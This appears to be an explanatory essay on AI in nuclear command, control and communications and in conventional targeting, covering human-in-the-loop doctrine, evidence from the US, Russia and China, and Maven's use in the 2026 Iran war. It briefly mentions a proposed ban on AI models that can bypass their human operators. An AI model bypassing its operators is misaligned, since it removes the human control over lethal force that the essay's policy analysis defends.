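# AI control of nuclear and other lethal weapons: the risk of catastrophe and the call for a new international social contract

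## How nuclear weapons are commanded, and what it means for AI to control a weapon

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people associate with human intelligence, such as recognizing images, using language or learning from examples. Armed forces use it to guide drones, pick out targets and sort through satellite and radar data, and it has begun to enter the systems around nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons, and older restraints on them are lapsing as AI arrives. The Arms Control Association noted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, the two largest, expired in 2026.

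A loose group of diplomats, scholars and Nobel laureates argues from these developments that humanity is handing its deadliest weapons to machines and that governments are drifting toward a disaster none of them wants. They believe only a new agreement among states, a kind of global social contract, can prevent it.

### The argument and its four premises

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from Normandie pour la Paix's *The Normandy Manifesto for World Peace* (2019), which six public figures, four of them winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, issued in Normandy on June 4 that year. They called the possibility of machines determining our fate "morally repugnant", warned of "sleep walking into collective suicide" and asked for a "New Global Contract". AI was a small part of the manifesto. Their proposed contract covered the elimination of all weapons of mass destruction, a stronger United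 Nations Security Council and a global budget for sustainable development.

*New Existential Risks to Human Civilization* (Waslekar, Greminger and colleagues, 2022) described a "gradual surrendering of human control on deadly weapons to machines". Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, also warned that "we could sleepwalk into a nuclear war" and listed "a new global social contract" among the remedies, in remarks summarized by Monthly Barometer (2023). In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Waslekar (2025) proposed a narrower remedy, an agreement among the major powers with testing standards, crisis-communication channels and a ban on AI models that can bypass their human operators. Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 made a similar appeal in their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly,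 2026), which includes a call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

The argument has four premises:

1. AI's control of weapons, nuclear weapons included, is growing.
2. That growth raises the chance of catastrophe.
3. States will not correct the problem separately.
4. An international agreement could correct it.

The premises are independent, so a reader may accept some and reject others. Someone may agree that AI is spreading through the arsenals and still think it makes accidental war less likely. Waslekar and colleagues themselves report the view that more AI in the decision cycle could reduce human error, which played a part in most of history's nuclear close calls. Someone else may accept the danger but expect each government to deal with it alone, since no government wants its own weapons to go off by mistake. In *A New Global Social Contract*,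 on the interview site Imaginize.World, Waslekar replies that the problems are "civilizational" while the responses are national. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) adds that no universal rules exist for the use of AI in war. The absence of such rules does not by itself show that states need them.

Sources differ widely on how much control AI is gaining over weapons. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the strong claim that AI is already killing people because armed forces use it to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". A guest commentator takes nearly the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), complaining that researchers and policymakers worry about AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI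 doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because someone can believe both that software will never launch a missile and that it will badly mislead the person who does. Whether misleading that person counts as AI "controlling" the weapon depends on what "control" means and, for nuclear weapons, first on how people control them now.

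### How nuclear command works

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. The American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Running and modernizing it will cost about $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

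The U.S. Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, listed five functions that this apparatus has to perform:

- *Detection, warning and attack characterization.* Infrared satellites and ground radars watch for missile launches, and analysts work out what is coming, from where and toward what. The American system draws on two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind does not pass for an attack.
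- *Adaptive nuclear planning.* Staff prepare plans for the use of the weapons and revise them as circumstances change.
- *Decision-making conferencing.* Secure links bring the president and the senior advisers together, wherever they happen to be.
- *Receiving and executing presidential orders.* The order has to reach the bombers, the submarines and the crews of land-based missiles, and they have to be able to recognize it as genuine.
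- *Management and direction of forces.* Commanders keep the weapons and crews deployed, maintained and ready, and direct them once a decision exists, including a decision to stop.

AI could be used in any of these, but the work would be quite different in each, so the phrase "AI in NC3" is too broad to reason with. In detection, a program might label infrared images. In planning, it might draft attack plans, and in the execution of orders, it might check whether a message is authentic.

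American doctrine also separates command from the means of carrying it out. Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, stresses this difference in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 as the means by which that authority reaches the forces. A machine could take over much of NC3 without holding any of the president's authority. Most official assurances about AI concern that authority, while most of the worry is about NC3.

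The nuclear command system is built around what practitioners call the "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernization for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) uses the technical terms for these two requirements. Positive control ensures that the forces can always use the weapons exactly as ordered, and negative control ensures that nobody can use them without explicit presidential authorization.

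Positive and negative control conflict, as Lewis and Tertrais (2019) point out in *The Finger on the Button*. A lock that needs a code from the capital strengthens negative control, but it weakens positive control if an enemy destroys the capital before the code goes out. States have sometimes eased the problem by letting lower-level commanders fire on their own judgment. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which hand over this ability early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, the condition in which rivals can confront each other without escalating to nuclear use. Giving the ability to a machine would be a similar delegation, except that a commander, unlike a machine, can notice something the planners did not foresee.

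The always/never rule doesn't protect against an authorized launch based on false information, which matters a good deal for AI. Negative control protects only against *unauthorized* use. Suppose faulty software gives a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president believes it and orders a strike in reply. The order is genuine, the codes match, and the crews obey. Positive control has worked as intended and nobody has breached negative control, but the president has started a nuclear war in response to an attack that never happened. The only protection against that outcome is the judgment of the person who decides and the quality of the information that person receives.

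### Who can order a launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order (Congressional Research Service, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, 2024). If sensors detect an attack or some anomaly, the defense secretary and the top commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join the president on an emergency call to describe what may be coming and explain the options. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that reportedly includes a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, for an alternative. To give the order, the president reads out identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit".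 The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which carries it out.

Advisers can influence this process at several points, but they cannot stop it. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Officers must obey lawful orders from a competent authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

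The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to this in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). It argues that the system's designers tried to remove obstacles to presidential action, although an immediate decision is necessary only in exceptional cases and most scenarios would leave time to involve several people. Defenders answer that the president can always wait for more information, and that both prompt and delayed options together strengthen deterrence.

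In practically every nuclear-armed state, according to the Nautilus Institute, a single head of state holds the authority to order nuclear use. Russia's president, for instance, also has a nuclear briefcase. Arrangements do vary, though, from one person to a collective body, with the United States at the one-person end. This concentration of authority matters for AI because anything that shapes one leader's beliefs, over what may be a few minutes, shapes the decision.

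### Machine learning, language models and autonomous weapons

Most current AI relies on machine learning. To build a program that recognizes missile launchers, for example, engineers give it many examples and adjust it until its answers match them, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The program can then label images it has never seen, usually with a score for how likely the label is to be right. Such programs do worse when examples are scarce. Nuclear attacks have been extremely rare, and Waslekar and colleagues note that a program meant to recognize one would have to learn from simulations.

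Large language models are AI systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer and reason in words. A staff officer could ask one to summarize a week of intelligence reports or draft courses of action. Such a model becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to other software and let it carry out tasks by itself. In Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Tamlyn Hunt calls these models a "black box" because nobody can say with confidence how one reached a given answer or what it will do in a new situation.

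An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not need machine learning, since a fixed rule about an object's speed and heading may be enough to trigger it. Conversely, a very capable language model that only summarizes reports has no autonomy over force. Public argument often confuses autonomy with AI. Waslekar distinguishes them, observing that today's hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver in flight at more than five times the speed of sound, run on conventional automation, not AI.

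### A scale of control

A machine can take part in a decision to use force in at least five ways. In each successive row of the table, the person does less at the moment of decision.

| What the machine does | What the person still does | An illustration from nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts data | Judges what the data mean | Software picks unusual satellite images out of thousands for an analyst |
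| Assesses a threat | Decides whether to believe the assessment | Software reports a probable missile launch, with a confidence score |
| Proposes options | Chooses one, refuses all or asks for others | Software ranks possible responses for a leader |
| Acts unless a person stops it | Watches, and can intervene | A strike begins after a countdown that an officer can cancel |
| Acts alone | Sets the conditions beforehand | A strike begins when sensors register those conditions |

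Sorting, assessing and proposing are forms of decision support that leave a human *in the loop*, meaning that a person must act before the system can use force. The human is *on the loop* if the machine acts unless a person stops it, and *out of the loop* if the machine acts alone. For nuclear weapons the last two illustrations are hypothetical, though the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for use if its leaders were dead.

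American policy uses this vocabulary. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself to warning and analysis. Congress used narrower language in a defense act for fiscal year 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the wider promise in 2025 and said in the same statement that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

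Even the wider promise only specifies where in the process a person must be. An analyst counts as in the loop whether they check each alert against raw data from a separate sensor or forward every alert the software produces. Removing an analyst who forwards every alert would only change the speed of the process.

The laureates at the Vatican ask for *meaningful human control*, as many people do, but leave it undefined. A workable definition is that a person has meaningful control when they have the information, the time and the authority to decide otherwise. A formal power to approve is not enough. The information has to include something besides the machine's own output, or the person has nothing to check that output against. The time has to be long enough to use the information. Authority means that a refusal halts the action and does not end the officer's career.

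This differs from a demand for accountability, which diplomats have found easier to agree on. The Group of Governmental Experts, meeting under a United Nations weapons convention, affirmed in its *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That settles who answers for an attack afterward, but an officer can be fully accountable for a strike she had no real chance to prevent. Some would say this is the worst arrangement, because the officer is blamed for a decision the machine made.

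Purely human systems may also fail this definition. Some analysts estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to decide during a surprise missile attack, relying on satellites and radars that no president could inspect. Human control would be weak in that case even without AI. The fair comparison is therefore between a given system with AI and the same system without it. Software that sorts sensor data faster might give the president a few more minutes, which would make human control more meaningful. Software that encourages an enemy to strike faster, or staff to stop double-checking, would make it less meaningful.

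### Three invented cases

The scale and the definition can give different results for the same case. Made-up examples show this more clearly than real ones, where the facts are usually in dispute.

Suppose an officer approves forty targets an hour, which gives her ninety seconds for each. Software proposes the targets, and nothing happens until she presses a key, so she is in the loop. Over an eight-hour shift she sees 320 targets, and if the software is wrong one time in twenty, sixteen of them are mistakes. Whether she has any control depends on what she can do in the time she has. Ninety seconds may be plenty if her screen shows live video of a tank in an open field. But if she sees only the software's own label and score, more time would not help her much, because she has no independent information.

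Her refusal rate is also inconclusive, since a perfect reviewer of that software would approve nineteen targets out of twenty too. Her commander could learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches almost none, the software is choosing the targets, regardless of how the regulations describe her role.

In the second case, a head of state in a crisis sees three options that software has chosen. The leader has complete authority to pick freely among them, but if there were twenty feasible plans, the software has ruled out seventeen and the leader only two. If one of those seventeen was to wait an hour, the leader did not decide against waiting, because the software never presented that option.

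This problem partly predates AI, since the American president's book of war plans is also a short menu that somebody else wrote. But the people who wrote it were not working against a deadline, their superiors could review the plans, and they can explain why a plan is in the book. The president can also ask Strategic Command for something different if time permits. Leaders who choose from a machine-made menu keep meaningful control if they know that software made it, can find out what it left out, and have time to ask for more. The first condition matters because leaders cannot question an influence they have not noticed, and Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, outside the formal nuclear apparatus, may shape what they believe without their knowing that AI was involved.

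The third case is a missile-defense battery that fires by itself at incoming missiles, because they arrive faster than any crew could respond. It is at the far end of the scale, where the machine acts alone, but human control over it can still be quite good. A commander decides when to switch the battery on, which part of the sky it covers and how fast an object must be moving before it fires. The commander has time to think about these choices, can consult the results of many test firings, and can switch the battery off when airliners are nearby. A mistake could still be terrible if the battery fired on an aircraft with people aboard, but the harm would be limited.

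The same arrangement for nuclear retaliation would have none of these advantages. Nobody could test it against a real attack, the people who set its conditions could not foresee the circumstances of a war, and a single error would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The far end of the scale is therefore tolerable for some uses but not for others. The middle sounds safe because a human is in the loop, but that human may have almost no control. For example, the officer with forty targets an hour may have less say over who dies than the commander of the automatic battery.

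### In what sense AI could control an arsenal

In every nuclear state, the authority to order a launch belongs to people, not AI. Waslekar, who thinks the danger is extreme, concedes that none of the five biggest nuclear powers says it uses AI in its launch command systems, though he calls this "true but misleading". There are also reasons to expect governments to keep that authority. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, told Hunt that governments are less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. But he said a state that fears AI-made disinformation might have a motive to give AI control, because it might come to trust a machine more than its own officials to recognize false information.

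The same sentence can be true as a statement about influence. If software supplies the warning, estimates the size of the attack and drafts the replies, a leader may issue a lawful order whose content was settled before the conference began. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, warned in 2026 that growing reliance on AI inputs increases the risk of "losing meaningful human control", even where a human decides. Waslekar goes further and predicts that AI may be the "driving force" behind launch decisions as early as the 2030s. He supports the date mainly with a forecast that response times will shrink, for which he gives no source.

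Influence alone is too weak a test of control, however. A weather forecast influences a ship's captain but does not command the ship, because the captain can look at the sky, call another station or stay in port. Influence becomes control when such alternatives are lost. By that standard, AI controls a nuclear decision to the extent that the person making it could not, in practice, have found out that the machine was wrong and acted on the discovery.

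The practical dispute is about how to secure that ability. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) assumes that the broad political principle of human launch authority means nothing until it is turned into operational safeguards. A count of military AI programs is therefore poor evidence that AI's control is growing. One system that filters leaders' options could leave them with very little to decide, while a hundred that sort images could simply leave them better informed. The relevant evidence is which tasks the machines perform and whether the people beside them can still check the result and refuse it. For nuclear forces, that evidence is incomplete and partly secret. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that nothing indicated that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear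 Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already underway.

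## What AI does in nuclear forces today

Computers have helped run nuclear forces since the late 1950s, when the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) to defend North America against Soviet bombers. SAGE combined data from hundreds of radars into one picture and assigned interceptors to targets, a job that would otherwise have taken many people working very fast. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) treats it as AI by the standards of its time. By the 1970s, according to Hays, American satellites used automated recognition to tell the heat of a missile launch from the background.

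Whether AI's role in nuclear forces is growing depends partly on what counts as AI. AI entered nuclear command almost seventy years ago if the term covers any software that takes over human work, but there is much less public evidence of its use if the term covers only machine learning. This ambiguity explains some apparent contradictions. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no nuclear state showed signs of intending to put AI directly into NC3, although McDonnell and colleagues had already listed AI in American warning systems as a certainty. McDonnell and colleagues counted older automation as AI, and Shanahan apparently did not.

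### The picture in early 2022

McDonnell and colleagues wrote their study at the research organization CNA for the US State Department. They did the research mainly between October 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They used open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin to estimate how far each of the three largest nuclear powers had gone with each possible use of AI, and they rated how likely each estimate was to be right. In these ratings, "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "likely" 55 to 80 percent. "Classic AI" is their term for methods other than machine learning.

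| Task | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of attack | Definitely uses classic AI to combine sensor data; unclear whether it uses anything newer | Very likely working to add AI to its warning radars | Roughly even odds that it is working on AI for warning |
| Planning nuclear use | Likely exploring or pursuing several uses | Almost certainly uses AI to model the military and political situation | Unclear, apart from weapon guidance |
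| Supporting leaders' decisions | Unclear whether aids for conventional war will move into nuclear work | Almost certainly uses AI aids, many of them probably simple | Very likely exploring AI to combine data for commanders |
| Sending orders | Uses classic AI to transmit launch messages | Almost certainly automates part of the process | Very likely exploring classic AI to defend its networks |
| Assessing damage after a strike | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

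Many of these entries are inferred from indirect evidence. For example, McDonnell and colleagues gave roughly even odds that the United States was exploring AI to match nuclear weapons to targets, but the only support they cited is an Army experiment with a similar tool for ground combat. The Russian entries they were most confident about concern the National Defense Management Center, which serves the whole Russian military. One section of the center helps coordinate the nuclear forces, but they found no evidence that this section used AI.

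### Newer American work, function by function

American work on machine learning for missile warning appears to be experimental. In January 2026, Hays described efforts to combine sensor data to help tell real launches from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has tested algorithms that pick missile trajectories out of cluttered data. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described existing warning systems as semi-automated and AI as something that could improve how they process, verify and present information.

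If a single program merges the satellite and radar streams before anyone sees them, a fault in that program could undo the protection that two independent kinds of sensor provide. Hays warns that automation might speed up the process so much that it bypasses the sensors needed to confirm a first indication. Showing operators the raw streams beside the merged one would avoid much of this problem, if they had time to check all three.

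AI is mostly a proposal in planning and in the president's emergency conferences. Hays imagines something like a war game, run in near real time, that would estimate how an adversary might react to each American move and point out options that advisers had overlooked. He also says the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3, which he attributes to both prudence and ambivalence. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, reasonably worries that a president could one day receive a list of retaliatory strikes devised by algorithms, and he wants states to rule out using AI to select nuclear targets.

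Much of the transmission of orders is already automated. After a president decides, the Pentagon and Strategic Command turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code that goes out over several separate channels. Missile crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act independently before anything launches. AI might find a way around jammed or damaged channels faster than a person could, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software agents that defend military networks by themselves. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk, because a program that redirects messages could accidentally leave out someone who should take part in the decision. The electronic locks on most American warheads were designed to slow the process down, which conflicts with the usual reason for adding AI, to speed it up.

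AI carries the least risk in the day-to-day management of the forces. It could predict when an antenna will fail, monitor the condition of sensors or play the adversary in a training exercise. Hays puts all of these uses in his lowest category of risk. They also have close civilian equivalents, so AI may well spread to them first.

### American policy from 2025 to 2026

Official statements about AI became more confident in the space of a year. In his March 2025 testimony, General Cotton said Strategic Command needed more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". So the command wanted AI in its nuclear systems but had not yet put much of it there. That aim is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement, six months later, that no state showed any such intention. In March 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll,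 told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission.

Correll's statement is the best official evidence that AI's role is growing. He said AI helped to analyze and interpret "vast data streams", but he did not name the streams or the systems. Strategic Command has not said whether the analysis takes place inside the warning network or in an ordinary intelligence office whose reports go to the same commanders.

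Public budget figures are also too broad to show how much money goes to AI. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports $593.8 million for Strategic Command's operations in fiscal 2026, and cites an estimate of $946 billion over ten years for American nuclear forces as a whole.

American law has moved more slowly than the command. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 lists three things that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. All three concern weapons and orders, so the section is narrower than the military's promise to keep a "human in the loop", which also covers warning. The administration repeated that promise in its 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

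The U.S. National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, did more to encourage military AI than to restrict AI in nuclear forces. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed its adoption, though others require the Pentagon to write standards for its use. The Federation of American Scientists' survey of the act's nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, covers missiles, bombers and a program for developing new warheads faster, but lists nothing on AI.

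In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stricter rule for fiscal 2027. It would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill with the same aim. The annual defense act was still a bill in December 2026, when Representative Mike Rogers introduced the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

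The Senate draft's ban on machine launch decisions would turn a policy that a president can change alone into law. But no American official has proposed letting machines make those decisions, and the ban's wording does not cover software that warns, estimates or recommends. The draft's other requirements could affect such software more, if they apply to it. They include realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and a record of failures and near misses. The office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

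### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

Russia told the same treaty conference in May 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this approach "an immutable constant". This describes who has authority but doesn't identify which systems use AI. McDonnell and colleagues found that Russian military writers also insist on a human in the loop for nuclear operations and are well aware of both the hype around AI and the danger of design errors. Even so, questions remain about how Perimeter, the partly automatic Soviet system, works now.

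Russia has reasons to automate some parts of its nuclear forces more and others less. Its generals expect American AI to make their mobile missiles easier to find, which gives them a reason to speed up warning and command. They also worry that an enemy could attack through the AI, so they have reason to keep it away from the most sensitive systems. Public sources do not show how Moscow has settled this.

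China is harder still to assess. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to bring AI into national defense quickly, and its armed forces write at length about "intelligent warfare". Yet McDonnell and colleagues found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about AI in China's own nuclear operations. They concluded only that Beijing would probably consider many uses, given its enthusiasm for the technology and its fear of falling behind. A commentary in AI Frontiers cites a newer study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese military had published, none of which was for nuclear decisions. A sample this large is evidence against an open Chinese effort to automate nuclear command. It is much weaker evidence against a secret one, since a military might not advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects.

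Less is publicly known about the other six nuclear states. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control, in wording much like that of the American promise. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. Britain also has an unusual arrangement in which the prime minister leaves written instructions for submarine captains to follow if all communication is lost. McDonnell and colleagues left India, Pakistan and North Korea out of their analysis because they thought the three largest powers had the most potential to use AI. The lack of evidence about these three countries and Israel doesn't show either restraint or secret progress.

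### AI outside the nuclear system

Even perfect knowledge of every state's nuclear command, control and communications systems would leave out much of what shapes a nuclear decision. Shanahan, who has made this argument most fully, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He said in 2019 that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause".

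His argument starts from the number of systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into them or could do so. AI is spreading through these ordinary systems without any decision about nuclear policy, and their output reaches the people who advise the president. The president's view of a crisis could therefore come largely from AI even if the government kept every promise about AI in nuclear command.

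Suppose an image-recognition program built for conventional intelligence mislabels a convoy of trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model to summarize the day's reports, and the summary leaves out the program's low confidence score. Another program, which estimates a rival's readiness for war, takes the summary as input and raises its estimate. The president's advisers, who don't know that AI was involved, now see two seemingly separate signs that the rival is preparing to fire, although both come from the same mislabeled trucks. All of this can happen without a failure in any part of NC3.

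This example is invented, but it combines several of Shanahan's concerns. Errors can grow as they spread from one program to the next. An adversary could also plant them, for instance with a faked recording of a general. Shanahan considers language models a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear command suggests, because staff already use them for everyday work and nobody has to disclose that a sentence in an assessment came from one. He expects AI agents to increase the risk, because giving them a task is easier than specifying everything they must not do.

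Shanahan describes ways AI could distort a decision but gives no case in which it has. He concedes that some of the effects may be no different from those before AI. Intelligence agencies have always passed on mistakes, and two reports that share a source are an old problem. AI could add volume, speed, and errors that are harder to trace. Language models have improved a good deal since he called them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence that informs nuclear decisions. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but leaders might check them less.

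American plans partly support his argument, because nuclear and conventional systems are becoming less separate. In 2024 Cotton welcomed AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". The Pentagon is also building a network to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, using AI to combine the data. Hays notes that the network is for conventional operations, but that its tools for detecting threats and sharing information are directly relevant to NC3.

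Shanahan wants governments to map how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to show the results to civilian and military leaders before a crisis. He also thinks American leaders should require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. A disclosure rule would be easy to adopt, but it would only work if analysts knew which of their sources had used AI, and many would not.

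### Singer's objection

P. W. Singer, an American political scientist who writes about the future of war, thinks much of this debate is about the wrong danger. In the AI Frontiers commentary of June 2026, he argued that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war, now or later, although funders have spent millions of dollars studying the possibility.

Some of his reasons are technical. A machine trusted with this decision would have to resist every enemy attempt to feed it false data, which has proved very hard, and it would have no nuclear war between two armed sides to learn from. Other reasons concern military needs. AI is most useful for finding and striking many small, moving targets over weeks of fighting, but nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Singer compares the first task to finding a needle in a moving haystack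 and the second to setting fire to a haystack in an open field.

Singer's main reason is political and doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. An elected president who would never let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice would be very unlikely to let one decide to go to war, and voters would punish the attempt. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch, and Singer sees Chinese military AI as a way to tighten control from Beijing.

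This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive, informed and able to give orders, but weaker for one who fears being killed before giving them, which is the situation the Soviet Union built Perimeter for. Singer also reads rather a lot into section 1638 when he says it calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, since the section refers to human action in *executing* a decision.

The more important gap concerns advice. Singer says leaders would not "blindly follow" an AI against their own judgment, and he is probably right about advice labeled as an AI's. Shanahan worries that AI advice will reach them unlabeled, in a satellite assessment or a paragraph of a briefing. Pride would not make a leader resist such advice, because the leader would believe the judgment was entirely their own.

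Singer disputes this less than his title suggests. He considers an AI arms race, weapons that leave leaders less time to decide, and miscalculation more likely dangers, and he thinks AI could make miscalculation worse through deception, its own errors and its users' overconfidence. He and Shanahan agree that people will make the decision and that AI may mislead them, but they have different priorities. Singer regards measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as largely symbolic and would rather regulate fast, maneuverable missiles. Shanahan would start by tracing where AI already affects the information that leaders receive.

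AI is doing more of the work of gathering, sorting and interpreting the information used in nuclear decisions. The evidence for this is strongest in the United States, where Strategic Command described AI as an ambition in 2025 and as integral to its work in 2026. The stronger claim, that machines are taking over the power to launch, fails because of Singer's objection, and public evidence from the three largest nuclear powers gives it little support. Whether AI has gained any control through this work depends on whether officers can still catch its mistakes in time, and no nuclear state has published evidence that they can.

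## What AI does in conventional targeting and autonomous weapons

There is much more public evidence about military AI outside the nuclear forces, because armies already use it in wars that journalists, lawyers and casualty recorders can examine. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that officers use to find targets and plan strikes. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 military personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

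### A strike in the Maven Smart System

The system grew out of Project Maven, an effort in the 2010s to help analysts process more video than they could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and Palantir took over. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the procedure that Maven speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for particular units.

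Suppose a truck is carrying a missile launcher. Maven first combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. An image-recognition program marks the truck as a probable launcher. Maven compares this with military databases and public sources, such as social media posts, and nominates the truck as a target. It then works out which unit is best placed to attack and proposes a munition and a direction of approach. The Pentagon's chief AI officer described these last functions in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

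A person then has to approve the strike, since Defense Department policy requires that humans select all targets. The officer can do this by clicking and dragging within a single program, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. After the strike, Maven helps assess the damage. Analysts also do their own review, which can have three stages. Cohen explains in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts go back through all the imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and why it mattered.

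Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Buildings and other fixed sites usually come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and human reviewers check each site again in the last day or two before a strike.

The Pentagon had connected Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Defense One argues that Claude recommends no targets and is mainly an interface between the operator and Maven's other parts. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Defense One's account is more plausible,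 because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than language models. Claude could still affect what officers believe about a site, since it summarizes documents for them.

Everything Maven does here is decision support, with a human in the loop.

### Speed and accuracy in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By about March 11, the American total was 5,500 and Israel had reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

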